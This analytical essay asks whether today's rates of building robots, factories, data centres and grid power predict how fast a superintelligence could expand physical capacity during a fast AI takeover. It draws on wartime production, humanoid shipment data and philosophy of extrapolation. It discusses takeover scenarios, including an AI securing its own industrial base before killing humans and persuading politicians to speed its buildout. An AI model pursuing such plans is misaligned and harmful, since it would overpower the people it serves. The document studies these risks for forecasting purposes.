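# Does the pace of human-run automation predict how fast a superintelligence could build?

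## Why the pace of building matters to claims about a fast AI takeover

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans and human organisations at nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers and forecasters think such a system could gain control of the world within months or a few years of arriving. A common objection to this fast-takeover claim is that robots, factories and power plants spread slowly, and an AI that runs in data centres would need a great many of them before it could do without people, let alone overpower them. The usual answer is that most of the slowness comes from human firms having to coordinate, win permits, raise capital and find skilled staff, and that a superintelligence might avoid much of this. The dispute is therefore about whether the pace of human builders predicts the pace of a very different kind of builder.

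Definitions of superintelligence differ in what they compare the machine with. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public petition against a rush to build it, describes AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, compares it with large organisations instead. That comparison is more useful here because building factories takes an organisation. Both definitions cover only cognition, so neither settles how fast such a system could build. *From AGI to ASI* also warns that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and it leaves forecasts about robotics out of its scope.

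The physical buildout of robots, factories, mines, power supply and computing hardware can lag far behind progress in AI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes a scenario in which AI capability rises rapidly but spreads slowly, so laboratories race ahead while the outside economy barely changes at first. AI 2027, a forecast in story form, follows this pattern for a while, with better software taking AI to superintelligence in about a year. Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, describes the result in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* as a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. The dispute is about how fast the physical buildout could proceed from that point.

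### Doubling times and who directs the work

Most writers on the subject give growth as a doubling time, the time a stock takes to double. At a continuous growth rate g,

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g.

The latest doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, according to Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note that the research group Forethought released for feedback. That makes the growth rate g about 0.69 / 6, or 12% a year. If the stock doubled every year, it would grow 64-fold in six years.

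The doubling times that people propose differ enough to decide by themselves whether a fast AI takeover is plausible. Fourfold growth takes two doublings, and thousandfold growth takes about ten.

| Doubling time | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12 years | 60 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |

At six years, even the modest target would take longer than "months or a few years", while even the huge one would fit within that period at two weeks. At one year, the answer depends on how much new capacity a takeover would need.

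Rates of building should also be distinguished by who directs the work. The human-directed rate is the speed of a physical buildout that people plan, finance, permit and manage. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) is unusually explicit that it estimates this rate. It assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run things, and it does not try to model a superintelligence in charge. The AI-directed rate is the speed of a buildout that AI plans and manages, whether humans or robots do the physical work. Nobody has measured that rate for a superintelligence, because none has existed, so every figure for it is inferred from something else.

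### The argument from slowness

Written out, the case against a fast takeover has three premises.

1. Physical automation is slow today.
2. What makes it slow today would also hold back a superintelligence.
3. A takeover needs new physical capacity, and a lot of it.

If all three premises hold, the fast-takeover claim is false, however clever the AI is. The first two imply that building would be slow even if an AI directed it, and the third implies that a takeover could not happen until enough had been built.

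The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder gives the first two premises a vivid form in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024). She grants part of the fast view's case about AI itself: she expects AI to outsmart humans before long and to improve its own algorithms. But she does not believe that this will set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway in which AI keeps improving AI, because she thinks energy and data will limit it. She also rejects the idea that robot factories will multiply across the desert within a few years, because "everything that needs to be done by people is very slow". She puts the robot revolution at "decades at best". (Her target is the forecast of explosive growth. She does not go on to argue that a takeover would need the robots.)

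In that sentence she says that people limit the pace, but the passage around it gives another reason too. She argues that nobody can ramp up one advanced product without ramping up all its components, and the mines and transport behind them. An AI that replaced the planners and workers would remove the delays that people cause, but it would still need the components. The supply chain therefore supports premise 2 better than the slowness of people does.

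Some writers who otherwise expect a fast pace support the third premise. Davidson and Hadshar say that many routes to AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, which is a weaker claim than saying all routes do. Alexander notes that an AI hostile to humans would want its own industrial base before killing them, to keep the power on. Some authors reject the premise outright.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used an ensemble of language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI risk in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. Similarly, both sides of the debate over a fast AI takeover can mostly agree on today's building rates, with exceptions such as humanoid robots, whose output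 is growing fast from a tiny base. They disagree about premise 2, which is a claim about causes.

### The reply

The reply is that a superintelligence would not face the limits that slow human builders, which contradicts premise 2. Later sections call this claim the exemption clause. Alexander summarises the reasoning behind AI 2027 with an example from the Second World War. The American government asked Ford for a bomber factory, and three years later the Willow Run plant was producing a bomber an hour. If the bureaucrats of the 1940s could manage that in three years, the reasoning goes, then "superintelligence can do it in one". Alexander says he is sceptical of this step but can object only on vague heuristics.

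Those who give the reply do not all have the same brake in mind.

- For Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the brake is labour. However cheap machines become, nobody can manufacture more workers to run them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, would end that scarcity by operating robots, and he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. His calculation assumes no superintelligence and no new technology.
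- Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay Hossenfelder was answering, puts more weight on barriers that people create. In Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* he grants that regulation and public resistance would slow growth overall, but expects an industrial explosion wherever people lift the barriers, as military competition might force them to. Robots, he thinks, would add a few years' delay at most.
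- In Alexander's account Willow Run was quick because it had money, government backing, talented managers and Ford's existing capacity. He and his co-authors predict that superintelligences would get the first two by attracting investors and persuading politicians, would supply the talent themselves, and would buy the factories.

These versions can fail independently. Capable robots would relieve a labour shortage even under mediocre management, but they would not remove delays caused by permits unless somebody waived or evaded the rules. The robots also have to be developed first. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* complains that most stories of an intelligence explosion have the AI "solve robotics" without specifying what needs solving. Aschenbrenner does specify the remaining problem, which he says is mainly one of machine-learning algorithms, the sort his automated researchers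 would be good at. If much of it turns out to be hardware, or data that only physical trials can supply, his estimate of a few years' delay looks optimistic.

Even a short delay weakens the fast-takeover claim more than it weakens the forecast of an industrial explosion. Binder treats the time that businesses take to adopt AGI as negligible, since nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for his purpose, but the fast-takeover claim is about what happens after the superintelligence arrives, and three years of adoption would use up most of the time it allows.

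### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People on the fast side can mean any of four things, and the same evidence does not bear on all of them.

1. *Fast buildout is physically possible.* A single sound design or working example can establish this, and no record of slow human projects can refute it.
2. *A superintelligence would achieve it.* This turns on what the system could do, what it wanted and what people let it do, so evidence about regulation, incentives and AI-run projects counts here.
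3. *It would do so within a stated number of years.* The calendar can prove this one wrong, but only after a superintelligence exists.
4. *A takeover depends on it.* Building rates are beside the point here, because what matters is whether hacking, persuasion or engineered disease could do the job without new factories.

The easiest mistake to make is treating a possibility as a prediction. Binder uses data on what American industries buy from one another to calculate a rate that such an economy could reach. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to a forum remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems a little harsh, since Binder does argue that competition between states would make restraint hard to keep up. But that argument is about politics,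 and the production data provide no evidence for it.

Showing that a technology is possible does not establish when it will be built. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires. He was right, but the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Estimating how long a technology will take requires considering both how good AIs might become and how hard the technology would be to build, but Epoch AI complains that researchers in the current debate have thought hard about the first and very little about the second.

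The opposite confusion is also possible. Evidence that factories take years to build under human management is evidence about timing if premise 2 holds. It does not show that faster building is impossible, or that a takeover would have to wait for factories to be built.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The most-used timetable for the fast view comes from a note by Davidson and Hadshar. They call the process an industrial explosion, by analogy with the "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves AI. They expect it to start later and run more slowly than the intelligence explosion, in three stages that each have their own speed.

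With AI-directed human labour, AI takes over planning and management while people still do the physical work. Workers might wear phones or other sensors so that the AI could advise each of them in real time, and it would also redesign whole production lines and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from office workers who move into manual jobs. Together these multiply to 12, which they round to about ten times today's physical output. This tenfold increase is a one-off gain equal to 3.3 doublings, or about twenty years of growth at a six-year doubling time. It needs no new robots, but millions of people would have to follow the AI's instructions, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that regulation and human adaptability would govern how quickly it happened.

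**Autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace human manual labour, and the system as a whole can then copy itself. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make the machines, so no single robot would need to build another. With today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the first doubling would take about a year according to the main text, although an appendix concludes with a looser "a few years". Growth then speeds up as experience makes robots cheaper. The authors think the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

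Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the next three take nine months. After fifteen doublings, which take a little under six years, there are about 33,000 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes eleven days. Reaching that pace would take about two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and nearly ten if it doubled after every fifth. All of these times would triple if the first doubling took three years. The calculation ignores shortages of energy and materials, as Davidson and Hadshar do at this step.

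In the middle case, the number of robots grows only eightfold in the first three years, and the explosive growth comes after most of the fast-takeover window has passed. To take over within that window, the AI would have to succeed with only a few doublings or find a faster route.

The quicker route would be nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build a wide range of structures. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar put the limit at doubling times of days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the same sequence but call the robot factories "autonomous replicators" and the nanotechnology "atomically precise manufacturing".

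One reader of the forum copy of *The Industrial Explosion* thought its timetable was systematically too slow for a superintelligence. Another suspected that a superintelligence could get nanotechnology working with one laboratory and a few days, which would make the robot stage mostly irrelevant. Others thought the timetable was too fast. One of them pointed out that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make their own replacements. One reply was that this limit holds for current panels but not for every possible technology, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles in days.

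## How fast people build robots, factories and power plants

The argument from slowness assumes that physical automation is slow today. This is plainly true of industrial robots, but much less true of humanoid robots and AI data centres, where output or capacity has recently doubled in under a year. The fastest projects also finish several times sooner than ordinary ones. The pace of human-run automation therefore varies widely, and the argument depends on which pace one uses.

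### Industrial robots

The world's factories had about five million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' summary of its yearly count, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At 9% a year, the stock would double in about eight years (ln 2 / ln 1.09). The latest doubling took six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought, and the federation says the stock has more than doubled in seven.

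DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* gives the federation's figures more exactly, with 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed during the year. The stock grew by 9%, or only about 420,000 robots. The other 180,000 or so must have replaced robots that went out of service, so close to a third of new robots add nothing to the total.

Growth also differs a great deal by country. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Subtracting China from the world totals leaves about 249,000 installations elsewhere, against 248,000 in 2024, so China accounted for essentially all of the growth. Installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Manufacturers sell industrial robots across borders, so a supply shortage is unlikely to explain the fall in Germany. The eight-year doubling time measures how many robots people wanted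 to buy at today's prices and abilities, and is weak evidence of how many the industry could make if it had to. The federation expects slow growth to continue, with installations worldwide rising from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoids are the exception to the slow picture. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. It kept up that pace in 2026, although nobody agrees on the number. For the first half of the year:

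- Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted 19,100 shipments worldwide, against 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).
- Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put the total above 22,000.
- The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, as 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reported.

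Counterpoint has since added more than 16,000 for the third quarter, bringing its total for the year to over 38,000. At this pace, the twofold disagreement equals six months of growth, so it matters less than it seems.

What the robots do matters more. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) attributes most of the third-quarter growth to robots that serve the public in parks and shops. One theme-park operator expects to have about 1,000 by the end of the year. Use in factories and warehouses is still at the proof-of-concept stage. The robotics federation counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Buyers wanted many of those to generate AI training data, and carmakers trying them out typically had fewer than ten each. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments in early 2026, but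 "commercial" presumably includes theme parks. A robot that greets visitors contributes nothing to a physical buildout, so the six-month doubling time reflects early sales of a new product, not yet a growing supply of labour.

Commercial forecasters do not expect output to keep doubling every six months. Smart Analytics Global predicts about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million by 2030, or a doubling every 16 months. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030 implies a doubling every 13 months. At the six-month rate, output would grow from 60,000 in 2026 to 15 million a year in 2030.

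### What a rush for robots might achieve

The pace of building under ordinary demand is therefore a poor guide to how fast people could build in a hurry. Denain and Rivière tried to estimate that faster pace directly. They supposed that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so money was no longer a constraint, and asked how far production could rise in about three years. They mostly left out robots helping to build more robots.

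Their first method was to compare how much output multiplied each year before and during earlier emergencies. The doubling times in this table follow from those multipliers.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier during | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
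| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 2.5 years |

American output of fighter planes would have grown 22-fold in three years at the wartime rate, compared with not quite doubling at the pre-war rate. Rubber output grew faster still in proportion, but it started from almost nothing, and building the industry took four years even with the government paying.

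In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They apply that factor to robots and get doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for mature categories such as drones and robotic arms. Output of arms, the most common kind of industrial robot, has been doubling about every eight years, a yearly multiplier of 1.09. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives 2.4, or a doubling every 10 months. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.5, or a doubling every 20 months, which is a little slower than the slow end of their range for mature categories.

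These are doubling times for yearly output, and the stock responds later. If factories now make P robots a year, and output grows at a continuous rate g, the time they need to add S more robots is

t = ln(1 + gS/P) / g.

For industrial robots, the stock S is 5.08 million and annual output P is 603,000. If output doubled every 10 months (g = 0.83), the stock would take two and a half years to double. If output doubled every 16 months, it would take a little over three years. Both figures ignore replacements, which would lengthen them slightly. The next doubling would take only another 15 to 22 months. Still, if a wartime pace began on the day a superintelligence arrived, the first doubling would take up most of the fast-takeover window.

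The second method is to look for parts that would run short. Most would not run short soon. A million humanoids a year, for example, would use less than 0.1% of the world's output of cameras. The tightest constraint is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lowers a motor's speed to produce the force a limb needs. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Supply of another type of reducer sets the same limit, since the world makes two million a year and each robot needs four. Denain and Rivière think a sudden jump in demand could raise reducer output by a factor of 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

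That last range is the number of robots that the supply of gear reducers would allow if the robots have simple hands, not a forecast of production. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would cut the range to between 1.7 and 5 million. After accounting for the time it takes to build factories, Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Their historical comparison alone had given 10 to 30 million.

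Factories making ten million humanoid robots a year would need about 110 million square feet of floor space, roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A large country could find that many people without much trouble. But billions of people do physical work today, so ten million robots a year would add little to the world's labour for some time, even if each one worked around the clock.

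### Factories

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a new factory takes one to two years to build. Denain and Rivière say it usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. As a fast example, they cite Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months.

Tesla built its Shanghai factory at least three times as fast as a typical Western one, but only 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast as ordinary Chinese factories. Most of its lead over Western factories therefore reflects how quickly factories are built in China. The eight months run from groundbreaking to trial cars, so they exclude planning and the increase to full production.

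Western builders can nearly match that speed by converting existing factories. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months, and Denain and Rivière think American car plants could generally be refitted in 6 to 10 months. This works only while there are suitable plants to convert, so a buildout that outgrew the existing car industry would need new plants built on undeveloped land.

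Speeding up construction also speeds up the growth in the number of factories, but by a smaller factor. Suppose a factory takes two years to build and then needs two more years to turn out the machinery for a second factory like itself, so that each generation takes four years. If builders make construction three times as fast, cutting it to eight months, a generation still takes two years and eight months, and growth is only one and a half times as fast.

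### AI data centres

Colossus, the computing centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, is a recent example of fast construction. NVIDIA, which made the processors, says that it and xAI built the facility and the computer in 122 days. Training began 19 days after the first rack of machines arrived.

How unusual this was depends on the comparison. Xataka On's *Elon Musk Surprised Jensen Huang by Installing 100,000 Nvidia GPUs* reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said a computer of this size usually takes four years. That would make Colossus twelve times as fast as normal, but three of those four years are planning, and Huang was praising a large customer. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as the typical time to build a data centre, which would make Colossus only 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

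At the largest scale the spread is similar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) followed 13 big American sites with satellite images and permits. The time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, about what a million American homes use, ran from 1 year to 3.6 years. (The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for its second Colossus site, and several other sites had yet to reach a gigawatt, so these are partly forecasts.)

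Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months, and the record for computing capacity every 7 months. At those rates, power grows 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, so computation per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year, a gain that faster construction could not have produced. US investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of GDP during the boom.

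This is probably the best current example of how fast people can expand heavy physical capital in peacetime, when they have the money and badly want the result. The growth is faster than that of other successes cited by Davidson and Hadshar, such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which each doubled about every two years while demand was strong. But this is a record at one site, and the largest site can grow faster than the industry as a whole.

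Many other data centres are late. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of those due to open that year could face delays, and it found no sign of construction at as much as 11 gigawatts of the planned capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that satellite analysis by another firm, SynMax, pointed to possible delays at 40% of American AI sites, though the companies denied it. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* reports that by October at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked that year. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for a project called Jupiter, and Oracle gave formal notice that events outside its control might delay or end the project. The Week's *Data centers* describes that case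 and adds that first-time developers account for almost half of the American data centre projects in development.

These delay figures are hard to use as measurements of building speed, because some of the projects were speculative, and a site where nobody has broken ground is evidence of how freely people announce data centres rather than how fast they build them. The developer QTS provides better evidence because it publishes the status of its projects. It has announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024, and Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* found that about a quarter of that capacity was still under construction, although QTS had committed to finish it by the end of 2025.

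### Power supply

Supplying a very large data centre with electricity takes longer than building it. Quartz (2026) gives 18 to 36 months to find a site, build the data centre and put it into service, but 5 to 10 years to plan, permit and energise the transmission lines it needs. Large transformers alone take an average of 128 weeks to arrive.

The wait has also been getting longer. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* puts the average time between asking an American utility for power and receiving it at four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The wait grew because projects became much larger and requests overwhelmed the grid operators, not because the physics of laying cable changed. High demand can therefore cut an observed rate by a factor of three or four, and trying to build everything at once could cause a similar slowdown.

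Builders in a hurry try to avoid the queue for grid connections. Colossus, for example, uses gas turbines on its own site as well as power from the local utility. Solar is the obvious candidate for building power plants fast, because panel production has been doubling every two years, but large solar farms that feed the grid also need connections.

### How far the records can be trusted

Dividing the ordinary time by the fast one gives a rough measure of how much room there is above normal human practice.

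| Asset | Ordinary pace | Fast case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed per year | doubling in 6.6 years (world, 2025 growth) | doubling in 3.8 years (China, 2025 growth) | 1.7 |
| Fighter plane output | doubling in 3.1 years (US before the shock) | doubling in 8 months (US during it) | 4.6 |
| Car-type factory, Chinese norm | 10 to 12 months | 8 months (Tesla Shanghai) | 1.25 to 1.5 |
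| Car-type factory, Western norm | 24 months or more | 8 months (Tesla Shanghai) | 3 or more |
| AI data centre | 12 to 18 months | 4 months (Colossus) | 3 to 4.5 |
| Grid connection, US average | 4 years (now) | 12 to 18 months (2022) | 2.7 to 4 |

The ratios mostly lie between 1.5 and 5. If people could speed up the whole robot economy by a factor of three to five, which is a generous assumption, a doubling time of six to eight years would shrink to between 1.2 and 2.7 years. That is close to the yearly doublings that Binder and Davidson and Hadshar expect from automation, but still far slower than doubling in weeks.

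There are good reasons to think that this is too generous. Records are the best of many attempts, and the best of many attempts looks impressive even when nobody has found a better way to build. Imagine a hundred equally competent builders whose projects typically take 15 months. Luck varies, so that one project in six finishes in under 60% of the typical time. If the logarithms of the building times follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the fastest of the hundred should take about

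15 months × e^(−2.5σ).

With σ = 0.5, which matches that amount of luck, the fastest project takes 4.3 months, or about 130 days. Colossus took 122 days. With a narrower spread of σ = 0.3, the fastest project takes 7 months. The spread is invented, but the example shows that ordinary variation can produce a ratio of three or four if enough people are building.

Luck probably doesn't fully explain how fast Colossus was built, because the same builder kept expanding quickly. Two years after the first 100,000 processors, Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* credited the Colossus sites with roughly 770,000, so the number had doubled about every eight months. If the builder had only been lucky the first time, it should have slowed to the average pace on the next attempt.

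But Colossus had advantages that most projects can't have. xAI put the first machines in an existing building, a former Electrolux factory, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. It also built Colossus with the company that makes the processors, which probably helped it get them ahead of other buyers who were waiting. In the wartime cases, governments could order whole industries to change what they made, and car factories switched to military vehicles.

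Some of this help could be extended to many projects at once. A government can suspend a rule for every builder as easily as for one. But it can't give every project priority for the same parts, because one project gets its transformers early by making another wait. The supply of empty factories is also limited. So a single record is good evidence that a project of that kind can go that fast with present technology, but much weaker evidence that a whole economy could.

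## When a rate measured under one director holds under another

People directed every project in the previous section. The argument from slowness uses those building times to predict how fast a superintelligence could build, so it needs a reason to think the times would carry over to a different director. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have long studied when a result from one setting applies in another. Their answers mostly depend on what produced the result, which we can seldom learn from the result alone.

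### Extrapolation and its circle

David Hume posed the problem in its most general form in 1739. Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument that no reasoning supports this step, which relies on unobserved cases resembling observed ones. People cannot prove that resemblance by logic alone, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, or from experience, because every argument from experience already relies on it.

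Hume's argument counts against all forecasts equally, so it cannot settle a dispute between two of them. A later puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman is more useful here. Goodman pointed out that some regularities support predictions and others do not. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, other pieces probably do too, but if one man in a room is a third son, nobody concludes anything about the other men. Now suppose that no car factory has ever gone up in under eight months, and consider two generalisations:

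- Car factories take at least eight months to build.
- Car factories take at least eight months to build when people are in charge.

Both hypotheses fit every factory so far. Their predictions differ only for factories with a different kind of director, and none exist yet, so another thousand human-built factories would support both equally.

The philosopher Daniel Steel asked how researchers can extrapolate between cases they already know to differ. Trott reviews Steel's book on the subject in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. The simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. But the less people know about the new case, the fewer differences they can name, so ignorance makes the extrapolation easier to justify.

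It would be better to check that the same mechanisms operate in both cases, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that the new case is similar in the ways that matter, we must already know how the cause works there, and then we don't need to extrapolate. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, thinks the circle is hardest to escape when nobody has yet seen the cause or its effect in the new setting. A forecast of the AI-directed rate is an extreme case, since the director doesn't exist yet either. Khosrowi calls assuming similarity without evidence "extrapolation based on hope".

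Steel's solution is to compare the two cases only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Feeding them to people to find out which animal is the better guide would be unethical, so researchers compared how each species breaks them down. Mice detoxify them extremely well in the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans do not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole path to cancer in humans.

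Part of this comparison is possible for a building project. Building materials behave the same whoever orders them, so engineers can study the steps that depend on them today, without a superintelligence. They can't yet study negotiating, scheduling or redesigning this way, and those are the steps where a new director might matter most. Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method can support predictions from the statistical data that economists prefer, and suggests adding qualitative evidence. For a construction site, that could be a daily log of what the crew was waiting for, which is better evidence of what held up the work than the completion date.

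### Relationships that hold until the rules change

Economists know a related problem as the Lucas critique. In the decades after the Second World War, they found that high inflation tended to go with high output, and some concluded that a government could keep a boom going by keeping inflation high. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the pattern would change once a government tried to use it.

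In his example, a supplier sees the price of its own product rise and can't tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices have gone up. It expands production only as far as it believes the former. The strength of its response is θβ, where β reflects technology and taste, and

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here τ² measures how much prices vary relative to one another, and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If both equal 1, θ is 0.5. If a new policy makes the general price level more erratic and raises σ² to 9, θ falls to 0.1. Suppliers then respond only a fifth as strongly to the same surprise, although β is unchanged. An economist with data from the old policy alone would have seen only the product θβ, and could have mistaken all of it for a fact about technology.

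Lucas was not accusing the economists of bad forecasting. He thought their short-term forecasts were good and would improve, but that this success was no evidence about what a different policy would do. The robotics federation's forecast for 2029 is in a similar position. It could prove exactly right under human management and still give no indication of what another director could achieve. (Lucas also had a theory of why the relationship would change, which is more than saying that it might. People who expect a superintelligence to escape some delay need an account of that delay too.)

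In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) formally derived the conditions under which researchers can apply an experimental result to a population they can only observe. Their running example is applying the result of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older ones. If half the people in Los Angeles are young and half are old, the treatment helps 20% of people there. If three-quarters of New Yorkers are old, it should help 25% of them.

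Now suppose the researchers have no record of age and know only that language skills, which tend to go with age, differ between the cities. The right answer is still 25% if the skills differ because New Yorkers are older, but it is 20% if New Yorkers are the same age and learn earlier. The recorded data fit both explanations, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ before they can choose a formula.

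As a remedy, Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing a diagram of the causes and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over. They complain that researchers prefer to list "threats" to a conclusion, which looks prudent, rather than state the assumptions that would justify it, which invites criticism. The dispute over a fast buildout has the same weakness. People can easily suggest that a superintelligence might avoid some limit or hit some unforeseen snag, but naming the steps that would take equally long under either director is much harder.

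### A simple model of project time

For building times, the simplest diagram has two parts:

T = H + P.

T is how long a project takes. H is human-made delay, which depends on who directs the project and can come from permits, negotiation, financing or scarce skill. P is process time, which a given production method takes no matter who directs it. H includes only delay that makes the project longer. If a permit takes twelve months while the builders wait ten months for a transformer, the permit adds only two months to H.

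Suppose two ordinary data centres took 18 and 15 months, one like Colossus took 4 months, and P is the same for all three. The table shows three ways to split the 15-month project.

| Process time P | Human-made delay H | Speed-up if H fell to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11 months | 3.75 times |
| 2 months | 13 months | 7.5 times |
| 0.5 months | 14.5 months | 30 times |

Each split reproduces all three building times exactly. Moving two months from P to H in every project leaves every total unchanged, so if people directed all the projects, we can't tell which row is true from completion dates, however many we have. The director's effect is hidden here, as the difference between θ and β was in Lucas's example.

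The data do rule out some splits. H cannot be negative, so P cannot exceed the duration of any project, and the shortest project sets the tightest bound:

0 ≤ P ≤ shortest observed T.

A finished project therefore narrows the bounds on P only if it took less time than the current upper bound. If somebody finishes a comparable data centre in three months, the upper bound drops from four months to three. If another takes five years, the bounds don't change, because the extra time could all be human-made delay. Even a thousand slow projects would leave the lower bound at zero. Raising it requires knowledge of the process itself. For example, an engineer who knows that a casting must cool for three days can rule out a two-day schedule for that casting under any director, without looking at past projects.

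The previous section raised the possibility that record times owe a lot to luck. That matters for predicting how long the next project will take, but hardly at all for this bound. A lucky builder avoids late deliveries and awkward inspectors but still has to carry out every step of the process. (Luck can shorten process time a little, through good weather for instance.)

The scope of the job matters more. Colossus went into an existing building, and its 122 days exclude the time factories needed to make the processors. Its record therefore sets an upper limit only on the process time for equipping one available building with parts already made. The process time for doubling the world's computing capacity, including the chip factories, could be far longer. Tesla's factory in Shanghai reportedly took 168 working days, which also excludes the time needed to make the machine tools and the steel.

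The bound also concerns process time alone. A superintelligence's own project would take

T(AI) = H(AI) + P,

and H(AI) need not be zero. Suppliers might refuse to deal with an AI, or governments might block its sites, in which case it could face delays that human builders never meet. With P at two months, a superintelligence that ran into six months of obstruction would need eight months, twice as long as the fastest human team. So the asymmetry defeats the claim that past slowness proves a fast buildout impossible, but someone who predicts a fast buildout still has to argue that H(AI) would be small.

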